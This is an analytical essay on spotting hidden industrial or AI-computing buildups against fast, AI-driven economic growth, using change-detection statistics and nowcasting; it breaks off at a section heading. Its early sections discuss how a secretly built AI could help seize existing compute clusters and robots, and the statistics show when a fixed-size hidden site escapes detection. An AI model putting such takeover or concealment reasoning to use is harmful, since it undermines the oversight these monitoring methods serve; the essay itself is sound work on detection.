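# Detecting an unusual industrial buildup when the whole economy is growing fast

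## What is being watched for, and how fast the background might grow

A buildup is an unusual accumulation of productive, computing or military capacity by one actor, whether or not that actor declares it. Governments and independent analysts look for buildups by measuring things that capacity needs or produces, such as electricity use, floor area or machine output, and comparing the measurements with what they would expect without a buildup. They have mostly done this in economies that grew by a few percent a year. Some researchers think artificial intelligence could raise growth of the whole economy to about 30 percent a year or more, which they call explosive growth. At that pace, analysts would find it hard to estimate what the measurements should be without a buildup.

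People who study the risks of advanced AI disagree about how reassuring this kind of monitoring is. The hopeful argument is that anyone who wants to overrule everybody else needs factories, power plants, data centres and weapons. These are large and take months or years to build, so others would see them going up and could respond in time. The premise that seizing power requires a physical buildup has good support. Damon Binder argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that military power still depends on industrial capacity. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar observe in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that many of the ways AI systems might seize control require new physical infrastructure.

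A new factory is informative to an observer only where new factories are rare. A reader made this point in a comment on AI 2040, a scenario that includes a plan for governing advanced AI by treaty. Under that plan, huge computing clusters and a robot economy exist legally. The reader compared it with an alternative in which the great powers dismantle the supply chain for AI chips. A cheat would then have to build robots, use them to build better robots, and go on from there to computing and drones. The reader thought others would very likely notice this in a world that otherwise had no advanced computing or robotics. Under the treaty plan, the cheat has less to do. A secretly built AI, smarter than anyone else's, could help its owner take over a few percent of the existing clusters and link them to existing robots and drones.

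Defenders of the hopeful view answer that power is relative. To dominate an economy that doubles every year, an actor has to outbuild it, so the buildup must grow with the economy and should remain a noticeable fraction of it. This argument holds fairly well for an actor that simply builds more than its rivals, but poorly for diversion, where the cheat builds little that is new. It fails for a weapon so advanced that someone could make it in a basement, which the same reader conceded would be a bad case under either arrangement. Detection therefore depends a good deal on how fast the background grows and on how observers decide that something stands out from it.

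### The basic terms

A water company checks a house for leaks by reading its meter every day. (The numbers in this example are invented.) The household uses 400 litres a day on average, and the daily readings follow a bell curve around that average with a standard deviation of 40 litres. The meter reading is the *indicator*, the measured quantity that serves as evidence. The 400 litres are the *baseline*, the level and path the indicator would follow if nothing unusual were happening. A daily reading above 500 litres raises an *anomaly flag*, and the company sends a plumber. The *false-alarm rate* is how often this happens when the pipes are sound, which here is about 0.6 percent of days, or once in 160 days.

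Now a pipe starts to leak 120 litres a day. The readings centre on 520, and about 69 percent of them pass the line. This percentage is the *statistical power* of the test, the probability that it raises an alarm when there is something to find. The *detection delay*, the time from the start of the leak to the first alarm, would be a day or two.

Suppose instead that the house has no leak but its ordinary use grows. At 3 percent a year, the average after one year is 412 litres, and the company sends a plumber unnecessarily on about 1.4 percent of days, a minor nuisance. At 30 percent a year, the average is 520 litres, the same as the leaking house used. If the company keeps its old line, it sends a plumber on 69 percent of days to a house with nothing wrong. It can raise the line in step with growth, but then it has to know the growth rate. If it assumes 20 percent and actual growth is 30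 percent, its expected average is 40 litres too low, a third of the leak it wants to find.

### Who watches, and with what

Observers of whole economies differ mainly in what information they can get. A government has tax, customs and grid records and business surveys for its own territory, but relies on satellites, intercepts and spies for other countries. Treaty inspectors, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspectors, compare an operator's declarations with what they find on site. Rival states and companies also get information from shared suppliers. Open-source analysts use commercial satellite images, building permits and company accounts.

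The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, uses some of the same methods. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, it draws on satellite tracking of AI data centres and of the gas-fired power plants that American developers plan to build beside them. About one-fifth of those gas projects had reached land clearing or construction, so an observer who used announcements as the baseline would expect far more building than is visible on the ground. The agency also found that open-data policies cover only 10 percent of the world's electricity consumption, so outsiders have to estimate much of what they most want to measure.

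Official statistics are thorough but old. Much of the growth debate below relies on tables that record what each American industry buys from every other. These tables come from a survey that the Census Bureau runs every five years, and Binder notes that the most recent set describes 2017. If the economy grows by 3 percent a year, a nine-year-old table describes an economy about three-quarters of the present size. If the economy doubled every year, the same table would describe one about one five-hundredth of the present size, probably with a different mix of industries.

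### How fast things grow now

The world economy grows slowly. It has averaged about 3 percent a year since 1900, doubling every 20 to 30 years, according to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The International Monetary Fund's October forecast was similar, at 3.1 percent for 2026 and 3.4 percent for 2027, according to Times of Oman's *IMF projects global economic growth of 3.1% in 2026* (2026). Electricity demand is growing at about the same rate. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* reports 3 percent growth in 2025, to 28,600 terawatt-hours (TWh), and forecasts 3.6 percent for 2026.

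According to the IEA, data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, 17 percent more than the year before, and consumption by those specialising in AI rose by 50 percent. The same analysis projects that all data centres will use 950 TWh in 2030. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the agency's projection for 2030 under governments' stated policies was roughly 1,000 TWh, which would require growth of nearly 16 percent a year from 2025. The agency's projections have been fairly steady. In 2025, the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* projected 945 TWh for 2030, with growth of about 15 percent a year.

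Computing capacity is probably growing faster than electricity use. The IEA's satellite tracking shows that the capacity of "AI factories", the most advanced data centres designed for AI, more than tripled in 18 months, which at a constant pace means more than doubling every year. The agency measured sites rather than chips, and Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, which suggests that computing capacity has grown even faster.

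| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| World economy, 2026 forecast | 3.1% | 23 years |
| World electricity use, 2025 | 3% | 23 years |
| Data-centre electricity, projected 2025–2030 | 16% | 4.8 years |
| Data-centre electricity, 2025 | 17% | 4.4 years |
| Electricity of AI-focused data centres, 2025 | 50% | 1.7 years |
| Capacity of "AI factories", recent 18 months | over 100% | under 1 year |
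| Explosive growth of the whole economy (definition) | 30% | 2.6 years |

So one part of the economy already grows at an explosive rate inside a whole that does not. As a rough illustration, a hidden site with 100,000 AI chips, eight to a server, would draw 150 megawatts if each server drew 12 kilowatts around the clock, and would use 1.3 TWh a year. The world's data centres together added about 70 TWh in 2025, so the site equals roughly 2 percent of their growth in one year. It is about one part in 630 of the growth in all electricity use, and would be one part in 6,500 if the world's electricity use grew by 30 percent in a year. Nobody would look for a single site in a world total, and 150 megawatts is a conspicuous load on a local grid. But if the growth of a national or regional total sped up by the same factor, a site's share of that growth would also fall about tenfold.

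### What an automated economy could do

The case for explosive growth depends on factories being able to build their own workforce. Today they can't, and extra machines are of limited use without extra workers to run them. If AI-directed robots could do all physical work, factories could make the workers as well as the machines, and output could go directly into expanding capacity.

Davidson and Hadshar divide the process into three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human labourers through phones or sensors, advising each worker in real time. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this would bring a one-off gain in physical output of about tenfold, which they get by multiplying a doubling from better workers, a tripling from better-run firms and another doubling from office workers who move into manual jobs. The second stage is the fully autonomous robot factory, where the relevant measure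 is how long the stock of robots takes to double. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar estimate about one year with present-day hardware and abundant AI to run it. The third stage is nanotechnology, very small machines that build things, for which they use fast-breeding animals as a guide and suggest doublings in weeks or even days.

They reach the one-year figure in two ways. First, they compare the value factories produce with the value of the factories' capital. American manufacturing in 2022 produced value equal to a little under half of its physical capital, so capital used only to make more capital would double in about two years, and better management by AI might cut that by a factor of two to four. Second, they calculate how soon a robot pays for itself. A humanoid that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year would take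 five months. They lengthen this to one or two years because new factories are expensive and building them quickly costs even more, then shorten it again because AI would replace the expensive human thinking that goes into making robots. Both estimates end near one year only after corrections of a factor of two or more, and these corrections are guesses, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. They call the piece a rough research note. They also expect growth to accelerate, with the number of robots doubling between one and five times before its growth rate doubles.

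Binder (2026), in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, takes the first of these routes and works it out industry by industry. He starts from the American tables for 398 industries, which give the steel, electricity, machinery and so on that go into each dollar of every product. To these he adds the buildings and equipment that each industry holds per dollar of output, and the rate at which they wear out. If *x* is the list of outputs of all industries, then on a path where everything grows together at rate *g*

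*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*.

Here *Ax* is what industries use up in production, *Dx* is what replaces worn-out capital, and *gKx* is the new capital that growth at rate *g* requires. Households consume nothing, and there is no foreign trade. Only one mix of industries solves the equation with positive output in every industry. Its *g* is the fastest growth rate the economy can sustain, called the von Neumann growth rate.

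Binder then adds, one at a time, the factors that slow growth. First, robots and computers have to replace the workers. Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and uses a middling estimate of the computing needed to match a human brain. Next, mining and energy become more expensive as good deposits run out. Equipment then takes an average of one month to come into service, and structures take six. Finally, people consume part of the output. The table gives the growth rate after each step for plants that run as they do now, around the clock with realistic downtime, or without ever stopping. The rates compound continuously, so 0.59 means growth of about 80 percent in a year.

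| Added in turn | As now | Round the clock | Never stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Dearer mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Household consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

With every drag included, the economy doubles in about three years at today's working hours and in 2.2 years if work runs around the clock. Only the lowest rate in the table, 0.23 or about 26 percent a year, falls short of the usual definition of explosive growth. The result is not very sensitive to the price of robots. Making both robots and computing ten times as expensive lowers the round-the-clock rate from 0.79 to 0.46, before the later drags are included. Energy matters more. A fully electric economy running on solar power with batteries grows at a rate of 0.45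 before delays and consumption are included. All these figures assume that technology stops improving once machines can do the work.

These speeds assume an economy already reorganised for growth, unlike the present one. In the growth-maximising mix, machinery rises from 1.1 to 17.1 percent of output and primary metals from 0.6 to 6.7 percent. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models how the United States would make this shift while households kept their current consumption. In his model, machinery and metals double within months, but electricity and other utilities, which he considers the best single proxy for the size of the economy, cannot double in the first two years. If half of output goes to investment and new capital takes half a year to come into service, utilities double in 4.3 years and again in another 2.3.

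In the early years of such a transition, even an economy with no unusual buildup would show a surge in machine building that looked, by past standards, like mobilisation for war, while its electricity use rose much more slowly. An observer who raised every baseline by the growth rate of the whole economy would therefore get false alarms from machine building and might miss a real buildup when looking at electricity use. Late detection would also matter more than it does at 3 percent growth, where a two-year head start means about 6 percent more production. Binder notes that in an economy that doubles yearly, the same head start means four times the production.

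### Why most economists expect about 3 percent

Most economists do not expect explosive growth. Their first reason is that output per head in the most advanced economies has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1900, a period that included the spread of electricity, the car and the computer. In an analysis that takes explosive growth seriously, Coefficient Giving finds no sign that this rate has risen and says it may have fallen. Anyone who predicts that AI will break this trend has to explain why it differs from those earlier technologies.

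A second reason is that labour and capital currently complement each other. More of one raises the value of the other without removing the need for it, as Trammell and Korinek (2023) note in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the theory. As long as this holds, the scarcer of the two limits output, and growth depends on technology that makes workers more productive. If AI automates many tasks but not all, the rest become the bottleneck, and spending shifts towards them. The economist Daron Acemoglu, in a widely cited estimate, put AI's contribution to American output at about 1 percent over a decade. Binder objects that this in effect assumes AI stays at its 2023 abilities, which seems fair given how much the systems have improved since. The objection bears on the size of the estimate but does not refute the bottleneck argument.

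Growth also depends on the supply of ideas. In the growth model that Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* explains, doubling machines and workers doubles output and also speeds up the discovery of ideas, which everyone can use at once without wearing them out. For most of history this feedback worked through population, because more output fed more people, who had more ideas. AEI's *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction* quotes Charles Jones, who points out that growth models assume a constant or growing population, an assumption that may not hold in future. On that view, growth slows by default, and AI might only offset the slowdown.

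Some doubt the models behind the projections. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* traces the projections to a family of models in which output rises in strict proportion to capital, so the thousandth machine adds as much as the first. With diminishing returns, the explosive growth disappears. Matt Clancy, an economist whom AEI also quotes, says ten years of 20 percent growth would equal about 90 years of progress at the old rate, and he is not sure any growth model can extrapolate so far beyond experience.

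Binder answers several of these objections. The growth he calculates doesn't depend on new ideas, so a shortage of them could not stop it. On bottlenecks, he argues that if humans still had to do one task in twenty, workers released from the other nineteen could take it on, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short again. The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that the released workers can do the remaining task. Theory mostly supports Binder on natural resources. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if land and minerals earn 5 percent of income and machines can do everything else, full automation still raises long-run growth more than tenfold.

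The remaining dispute is mainly over the premise that machines can do essentially all work at reasonable cost. If they can, both theory and industrial data point to growth far above anything on record. Binder agrees, and treats the standard forecast as an implicit prediction that full automation will not happen. But input-output tables can't show whether or when it will happen, or whether governments would permit it. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, thought that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is, which seems right.

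Observers therefore have to prepare for background growth rates that differ by a factor of ten or more. At the slow end, the familiar methods should keep working for national totals, because the IEA estimates that the extra growth from AI would make world energy demand in 2035 only 1 to 4 percent higher than it would otherwise be. Even then, the methods would be less reliable for data centres, where a buildup of computing capacity would be easiest to hide.

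## How change detectors work, and what growth does to them

The water company in the earlier example judged each day's reading on its own, which wastes information. A leak of 40 litres a day would push the reading past the company's alarm threshold on about 7 percent of days, so the first alarm would take about two weeks. Yet ten days of readings that average 440 litres instead of 400 would be hard to explain by chance. Methods that add up small deviations over time find such leaks sooner. They grew out of factory quality control, which Walter Shewhart's charts shaped in the 1920s and 1930s, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the mathematician Gary Lorden's work.

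### The cumulative-sum detector

The best-known of these methods is the cumulative-sum detector, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954. The observer must first describe how the readings scatter when nothing unusual is happening and how they would scatter during a buildup. Each new reading then goes through four steps.

1. Score the reading by its log-likelihood ratio. This is the logarithm of the reading's probability if there is a buildup, divided by its probability if there is none. Readings that fit a buildup better score above zero, the others below.
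2. Add the score to a running total.
3. If the total has fallen below zero, reset it to zero.
4. If the total has reached a threshold *h*, raise the alarm.

In symbols, the total after reading *n* is *W*ₙ = max(0, *W*ₙ₋₁ + *Z*ₙ), where *Z*ₙ is the score for that reading. Without the reset to zero, ten quiet years would leave a large negative total, which the scores from a buildup would have to offset before they could trigger an alarm. With the reset, the total always equals the evidence for a buildup that began on whichever date makes that evidence strongest, so the observer doesn't have to guess the start date.

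Suppose, as an illustration, that an observer takes one electricity reading a year. The baseline is known, the readings scatter around it with a standard deviation of 2 percent, and the observer fears a buildup that would add 4 percent. The score then works out as the reading's distance above the baseline, in percentage points, minus 2. With the threshold at 4.6, five invented readings would go like this:

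| Year | Reading against baseline | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1% | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | −1% | −3 | 0 |
| 3 | +3% | +1 | 1 |
| 4 | +5% | +3 | 4 |
| 5 | +4% | +2 | 6 (alarm) |

Three moderately high readings in a row trigger the alarm here. No single reading reaches three standard deviations above the baseline, a common threshold for judging readings one at a time.

The threshold, *h*, determines how often the detector gives false alarms and how long it takes to notice a real change. Lorden (1971) connected the two in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*. His argument treats the CUSUM as a set of simpler tests, one starting at every reading. Each test adds up the scores from its starting point and stops if the sum ever reaches *h*. When nothing unusual is happening, the chance that a given test ever stops is at most *e*⁻ʰ. The CUSUM raises its alarm when the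 first of these tests stops, and Lorden proved that the average time to a false alarm is then at least *eʰ* readings. An observer who will accept one false alarm in γ readings can therefore set *h* = ln γ, which is about 4.6 for one in a hundred.

Once a buildup has begun, the total rises at each reading by an average amount *I*, the information per observation. (Statisticians call it the Kullback–Leibler information.) The total has to climb to *h* in steps of about *I*, so

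delay ≈ *h* / *I* = ln γ / *I*.

Lorden also showed that when false alarms are rare, no other detector with the same false-alarm interval has a substantially shorter worst-case delay. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that the CUSUM is exactly optimal in this sense. The formula extends to many series whose readings depend on one another. *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2017) treats *I* as central to how well any detector can perform.

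Under this formula, the delay grows only with the logarithm of γ, so a hundredfold cut in false alarms, from one in a hundred readings to one in ten thousand, only doubles the delay. Halving *I* has the same effect, so the important question about growth is how it affects *I*.

### A growing baseline

An indicator that grows steadily follows a curve, but its logarithm follows a straight line, which is easier to work with. Let the indicator grow at rate *g*, compounded continuously, and let the readings scatter around this path with standard deviation σ. A buildup that adds a share *s* to the total raises the logarithm by about *s*. For readings that follow a bell curve, the information per observation is then

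*I* = *s*²/2σ².

Growth does not appear in this formula. If the buildup grows as fast as the rest of the economy, *s* stays the same and each reading adds the same amount of evidence, whether the economy grows by 3 percent a year or doubles. So the hopeful argument that a buildup must stay visible because power is relative holds statistically at any growth rate, provided that the observer knows the rate.

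A buildup of fixed size is different. Someone who builds one large hidden site and stops there has a share that shrinks as the rest of the economy grows. After *t* years it is *s* exp(−*gt*), and because information depends on the square of the share, each reading supplies

*I*ₜ = (*s*²/2σ²) exp(−2*gt*).

The evidence added by each new reading shrinks so fast that the total can't exceed a fixed limit. With annual readings, that limit is *s*²/2σ² divided by 1 − exp(−2*g*). An observer who has not raised the alarm by the time the total nears this limit gains almost nothing by waiting.

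In this example, a site appears all at once and makes up 4 percent of the indicator at the first reading. The noise is 2 percent, readings are yearly and independent, and the observer knows the growth rate exactly. The first reading provides 0.04²/(2 × 0.02²) = 2 units of evidence, and the threshold is 4.6. The table shows how much evidence the observer can expect to have accumulated.

| Annual readings | Constant share, any growth | Fixed size, *g* = 0.03 | Fixed size, *g* = 0.30 (35% a year) | Fixed size, doubling yearly |
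|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 10.0 | 8.9 | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| Ceiling | none | 34 | 4.4 | 2.7 |

At *g* = 0.03, the expected evidence passes 4.6 on the third reading, as it does for a buildup of constant share. At *g* = 0.30, it levels off near 4.4 without ever reaching 4.6. If the economy doubles every year, the first reading provides three-quarters of the total evidence that all readings would ever provide.

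The cut-off is less sharp than the table suggests, because the table shows averages and chance can push the total evidence above the threshold of 4.6. In the long run, the total ends above 4.6 in nearly half of cases at *g* = 0.30 and in about a fifth with yearly doubling. Lorden's rule also sets the threshold higher than necessary. In this example, a standard approximation gives about 500 years between false alarms rather than 100, and a threshold of about 3 would be enough for a 100-year interval. With that lower threshold, the observer would expect to find the site at 35 percent growth but still not with yearly doubling.

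More frequent readings could help a great deal. If the observer had quarterly readings that were as precise as the annual ones and independent of each other, the ceiling would rise to about 14 at *g* = 0.30 and nearly 7 with yearly doubling, both well above the threshold. But if each quarterly reading were twice as noisy, as it would be if the annual figure were the average of four quarters, the ceiling at *g* = 0.30 would be about 3.6, and quarterly readings would bring no gain. The ceiling depends on how many precise, independent readings the observer gets in each doubling time.

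*Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli, 2021) gives a general condition for signals that change after they begin. The accumulated information must grow faster than the logarithm of the number of readings. A signal whose information per reading fades as 1/*n* fails this condition, even though its total never stops rising. The information from a fixed-size buildup fades exponentially, which is much faster, so it fails too. The paper also simulates a signal whose average slowly returns towards its old value. The detector still raised alarms, but delays rose more than in proportion to the threshold.

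The same arithmetic helps the observer when a buildup outgrows the economy. The buildup's share rises, so each reading provides stronger evidence than the last. Liang and colleagues simulated a signal that began at one-thousandth of the noise and grew by about 49 percent per reading, and their detector typically caught it between the twelfth and twenty-fifth readings. They also applied the method to daily COVID-19 cases in three American counties and cities, starting on 15 June 2021 and using the previous 20 days as the baseline. The detector found the new wave in all three around late July. Cases had been flat during the baseline period, but an observer of an explosively growing economy would have no such flat period to use.

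### Not knowing the growth rate

So far the observer has known *g*. Suppose instead that growth next year may be anywhere from 30 to 50 percent, and the observer sets the baseline assuming about 40 percent. The true path may then lie up to 7 percent above or below the baseline after one year and up to 14 percent after two, while the buildup in the example adds only 4 percent.

If growth turns out to be 50 percent, a first-year reading with no buildup is 7 percent above the baseline and scores about 5, which is enough to trigger a false alarm immediately. If growth is only 30 percent, the detector misses a real buildup, because even a reading that includes it is 3 percent below the baseline. That reading scores −5 and resets the total to zero. A year later, the gap has grown to 10 percent.

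Observers are also uncertain about growth when it is slow, but the resulting errors are much smaller. If growth may be 2 or 4 percent, the baseline is uncertain by about 1 percent after one year and 2 percent after two. The detector in the example tolerates a baseline error of up to 2 percent, half the size of the buildup. Beyond that, its total drifts upwards even when there is no buildup. If forecasters get the growth rate wrong by a tenth of its value, the error stays within this tolerance for more than six years at 3 percent growth but exceeds it within the first year at 30 percent.

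Smaller errors also do harm, because a mistake in the baseline enters every score with the same sign and never averages out. In the example, a baseline just 1 percent too low makes false alarms about ten times as frequent. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) tested this kind of mistake on yes-or-no data. In one case, the frequency of "yes" rose from 0.3 to 0.6, but the CUSUM was set up for a rise from 0.4 to 0.7. Across all the frequencies in the test, the CUSUM set up with the wrong values did substantially worse than a method that assumed no values.

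The observer also has to guess the size of the buildup. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) shows that a wrong guess lowers the average score, which lengthens the delay. In the example, a detector set for a 4 percent buildup scores zero on average when the buildup is 2 percent. A wrong size is less of a problem than a wrong baseline, because the observer can run several detectors at once, each set for a different size. Running several baselines at once is less useful, because those that are too low will raise alarms even when there is no buildup.

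Uneven growth is a separate problem from not knowing the average growth rate. A good year often leaves an economy permanently larger, and the next year's growth starts from that higher level. The model above assumes instead that the economy returns to its trend line after every odd reading. Without that return, the observer learns little from comparing this year with an old trend line and has to compare it with last year. A buildup that jumps to a 4 percent share and stays there shows up in only one of these comparisons, in the year it appears. If annual growth varies randomly by 2 percentage points, that comparison supplies 2 units of evidence, and later years add none. So at any rate of growth, the total evidence is limited even for a buildup that keeps a constant share, and it continues to accumulate only if the share keeps rising.

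Nobody knows how uneven explosive growth would be. The variation might grow in proportion to the average, so that growth of 3 percent, give or take 1 point, became 30 percent, give or take 10 points. The evidence from that one comparison would then fall from 8 units, which is more than enough for an alarm, to 0.08, which is close to nothing. There are reasons to expect some increase in variation. Industries expand at very different speeds in Binder's model of the transition, so every indicator would need its own growth rate, and each rate would change as the economy reorganised.

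### Too little history

The natural remedy is to learn the baseline from past data. This works well in factories, where a machine may produce thousands of similar parts. Results in the statistical literature are fairly discouraging when there is little past data.

Lombard and Hawkins (2019), in *CUSUM Average Run Length*, report that a CUSUM using estimated values instead of known ones behaves quite differently from the theory unless the estimates rest on many hundreds of readings. Even that many may be too few, since in an example in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (2011), error in the average estimated from 1,000 past observations still substantially affected the interval between false alarms. *Nonparametric Cusum Charts for Angular Data* (2017) cites a realistic case in which estimating the noise from past data changed that interval by a factor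 of about a hundred.

Detection also takes longer. Ross (2013), in *Sequential Change Detection in the Presence of Unknown Parameters*, simulated a detector that starts without knowing the average or the noise, before or after the change. It allows one false alarm in 500 readings. For each size of change, Ross ran it 100,000 times with the change after 25 readings and 100,000 times with the change after 100. The last column below applies the delay formula to an observer who knows all of these values.

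| Size of change, in standard deviations | Delay after 25 readings | Delay after 100 readings | Delay formula, everything known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 335 | 107 | 50 |
| 1 | 64 | 17.5 | 12 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 5.5 | 3 |

Large changes can be detected even when the background is poorly known. The 4 percent site in the earlier example is a change of two standard deviations, and poor knowledge of the background roughly doubles the time needed to find it. A site half that size takes more than three times as long to find if the change comes after 25 readings rather than after 100. The smallest change in the table is nearly impossible to detect after a short history, because Ross's detector would raise a false alarm after about 500 readings even if nothing had changed.

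Newer methods have the same weakness. *Sequential Monitoring for Distributional Changepoints Using Degenerate U-Statistics* (Boniece, Horváth and Trapani, 2025) describes a method that compares new readings with a historical sample. It can reliably detect only changes larger than roughly one over the square root of the sample's length, so halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as much history. *TWIN* (2025) notes a similar limit for many commonly used procedures. Boniece and colleagues also have to assume that the history contains no change, and they offer a test for this. A buildup that began before monitoring started would break this assumption, as would a growth rate that was already rising.

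The studies in this literature use far more data than an economist would have. The simulations in *Online detection of distributional changes for time series in metric spaces* (2026) use 300 historical readings followed by 800 of monitoring. If the readings were monthly, the history alone would take 25 years, during which an economy growing by 30 percent a year would become about 700 times larger. Ross begins monitoring only after the twentieth reading. With annual data and the same growth, the economy would be 190 times larger before monitoring began.

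If growth were steady, the observer could fit a straight line to the logarithms of the readings and extend it. Five annual readings with 2 percent noise would give next year's baseline to within about 2 percent, and twenty readings to within about 1 percent. But growth is unlikely to be steady here. If the stock of robots doubled yearly and its growth sped up as Davidson and Hadshar expect, a line fitted to the last five years could easily mix growth rates that differ by a factor of two. Re-estimating the baseline from the latest data helps, but it risks counting the buildup as part of the baseline.

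Results are more encouraging for short production runs, in which a factory makes a small batch and moves on. In *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026), a baseline of only 25 samples gave a false-alarm interval of roughly 24 to 31 readings, instead of the intended 30. The paper still recommends at least 100 samples when the interval has to be reliable, but over a short monitoring period a rough baseline affects the interval only modestly, as long as the underlying process is stable.

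The other is the self-starting CUSUM, which Lombard and Hawkins defend. It can begin after as few as three readings, and it updates its estimates of the average and the noise with each new one. A transformation corrects exactly for the small sample, so the average time between false alarms is the same as if the observer had known the true values. This result holds fully only when the readings follow a bell curve.

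Critics objected that two people using this method will get different false-alarm rates because their first few readings differ. Lombard and Hawkins reply that the method requires fresh starting readings after every alarm, so the differences average out over many restarts. They are right about a factory, where an engineer restarts the chart repeatedly. But someone watching for a dangerous buildup during a single industrial boom may get only one start, so the critics' worry seems justified in that case. The first few readings matter most in such a watch, and *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) points out that estimated limits can make early false alarms more likely even when the average interval between false alarms gets longer.

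Forecasts from economic theory might substitute for missing data, but economists disagree so widely about future growth that using their forecasts seems more likely to slow a detector than to improve it. Ross compared his detector with Bayesian ones, which start from a stated belief about the likely values. A Bayesian detector could raise alarms faster and give fewer false alarms when that belief was close to the truth, but it became extremely slow when the belief put little weight on the true values.

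### Delay counted in doublings

When a danger is growing, a detector's delay is better measured in doubling times of the buildup than in readings, as statisticians measure it, or in months, as governments would. If the buildup doubles every year, even a detector that needs three annual readings allows it to grow fourfold between the first and the third, as much as in Binder's example of a two-year head start.

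The fast-growing signal that Liang and colleagues simulated shows the same thing. Their detector needed only 12 to 25 readings to detect a signal that began at a thousandth of the noise, but by the twelfth reading the signal had already grown about a hundredfold.

Another example separates the harm done by fast growth from that done by uncertainty. Suppose a buildup starts at 1 percent of an indicator and doubles every year, with annual readings, 2 percent noise and a threshold of 4.6 as before. The observer again knows exactly how fast everything else grows.

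| Yearly growth of everything else | Reading on which expected evidence passes 4.6 | Size of the buildup by then |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4th | 8 times |
| 30% | 5th | 16 times |
| 50% | 6th | 32 times |

Raising background growth from 3 to 30 percent costs one reading. That is a real loss, since the buildup doubles once more in the meantime, but the detector still works. Now let the observer know only that growth is somewhere between 30 and 50 percent. By the fifth reading, four years after the start, the baseline is uncertain by 29 percent in either direction, and the buildup makes up less than 6 percent of the indicator. The observer has no realistic chance of seeing it. (If everything else doubled yearly as well, the buildup would stay at 1 percent and expected evidence would pass the threshold on the 37th reading, far too late to be of use.)

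When delay is this harmful, it may make sense to design the detector the other way round, starting from the longest delay the observer can accept and then making false alarms as rare as possible. Mei (2006) takes this approach in *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution*. An observer who can wait for only one annual reading, and who wants at least an even chance of catching a buildup of 4 percent, has to set the alarm to go off at any reading at least 4 percent above the baseline. With a known growth rate and 2 percent noise, this produces a false alarm in about 2 percent of years, or once in 44 years, which most governments could tolerate.

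If the baseline itself is uncertain by 7 percent, treated here as a standard deviation, the same rule produces a false alarm in 29 percent of years, and an observer would soon learn to ignore it. The growth rate could be 40 percent in both cases, and the alarm would still work for an observer who knew that rate precisely. Uncertain and uneven growth therefore harms these detectors more than fast growth does, and measuring the background well is likely to help more than building a cleverer detector.

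## Estimating the current state of the economy from late and revised data

Central banks often have to set interest rates before official figures show the current state of the economy, so their economists estimate it from whatever data have already come out. This is called nowcasting. In the United States, for example, the first official estimate of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces, usually appears about a month after the quarter ends. Someone watching for a buildup could use a nowcast as a baseline. Nowcasts work fairly well in ordinary times, and their failures since 2020 give some idea of how well they would work if the economy grew much faster.

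### How a nowcast is made

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York publishes a nowcast every week, which Almuzara, Baker and colleagues (2023) describe in *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0*. The model uses 35 American data series, including payrolls, factory orders, housing starts and imports. It assumes that a few common factors make these series rise and fall together. In symbols,

*y*ₜ = μ + ι*g*ₜ + Λ*f*ₜ + *e*ₜ.

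Here *y*ₜ is the list of readings for month *t*, and μ contains their long-run averages. The trend *g*ₜ is the economy's long-run growth rate, which ι applies only to measures of output. The five common factors are in *f*ₜ, and the weights in Λ determine how strongly each factor moves each series. The movements specific to each series are in *e*ₜ. One factor affects every series, three affect only surveys, labour data and prices respectively, and the fifth exists only for the pandemic months of 2020.

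The model predicts each figure before its release. When the figure comes out, the economists subtract the prediction and multiply the difference by a weight that reflects how closely the series has tracked GDP in the past. Suppose, in an invented example, that the model predicted retail sales would rise by 0.5 percent, and they rose by 0.1 percent. With a weight of 0.5, the nowcast would fall by 0.2 percentage points. The economists do this every Friday for the week's releases and re-estimate the weights every quarter from data going back to 1985.

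Those data contain almost nothing that resembles explosive growth. The model lets trend growth drift, but it estimates the usual size of the drift from decades in which American trend growth fell slowly. It also scales down extreme readings so that one unusual month doesn't distort the nowcast. If growth jumped from 3 to 30 percent, the model would therefore probably treat the first months of the boom as outliers. Employment would also be a poor guide because payrolls don't include robots, yet labour data produced 18.5 percent of the nowcast's movement in 2021 and 2022.

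### Lags, revisions and adjustments

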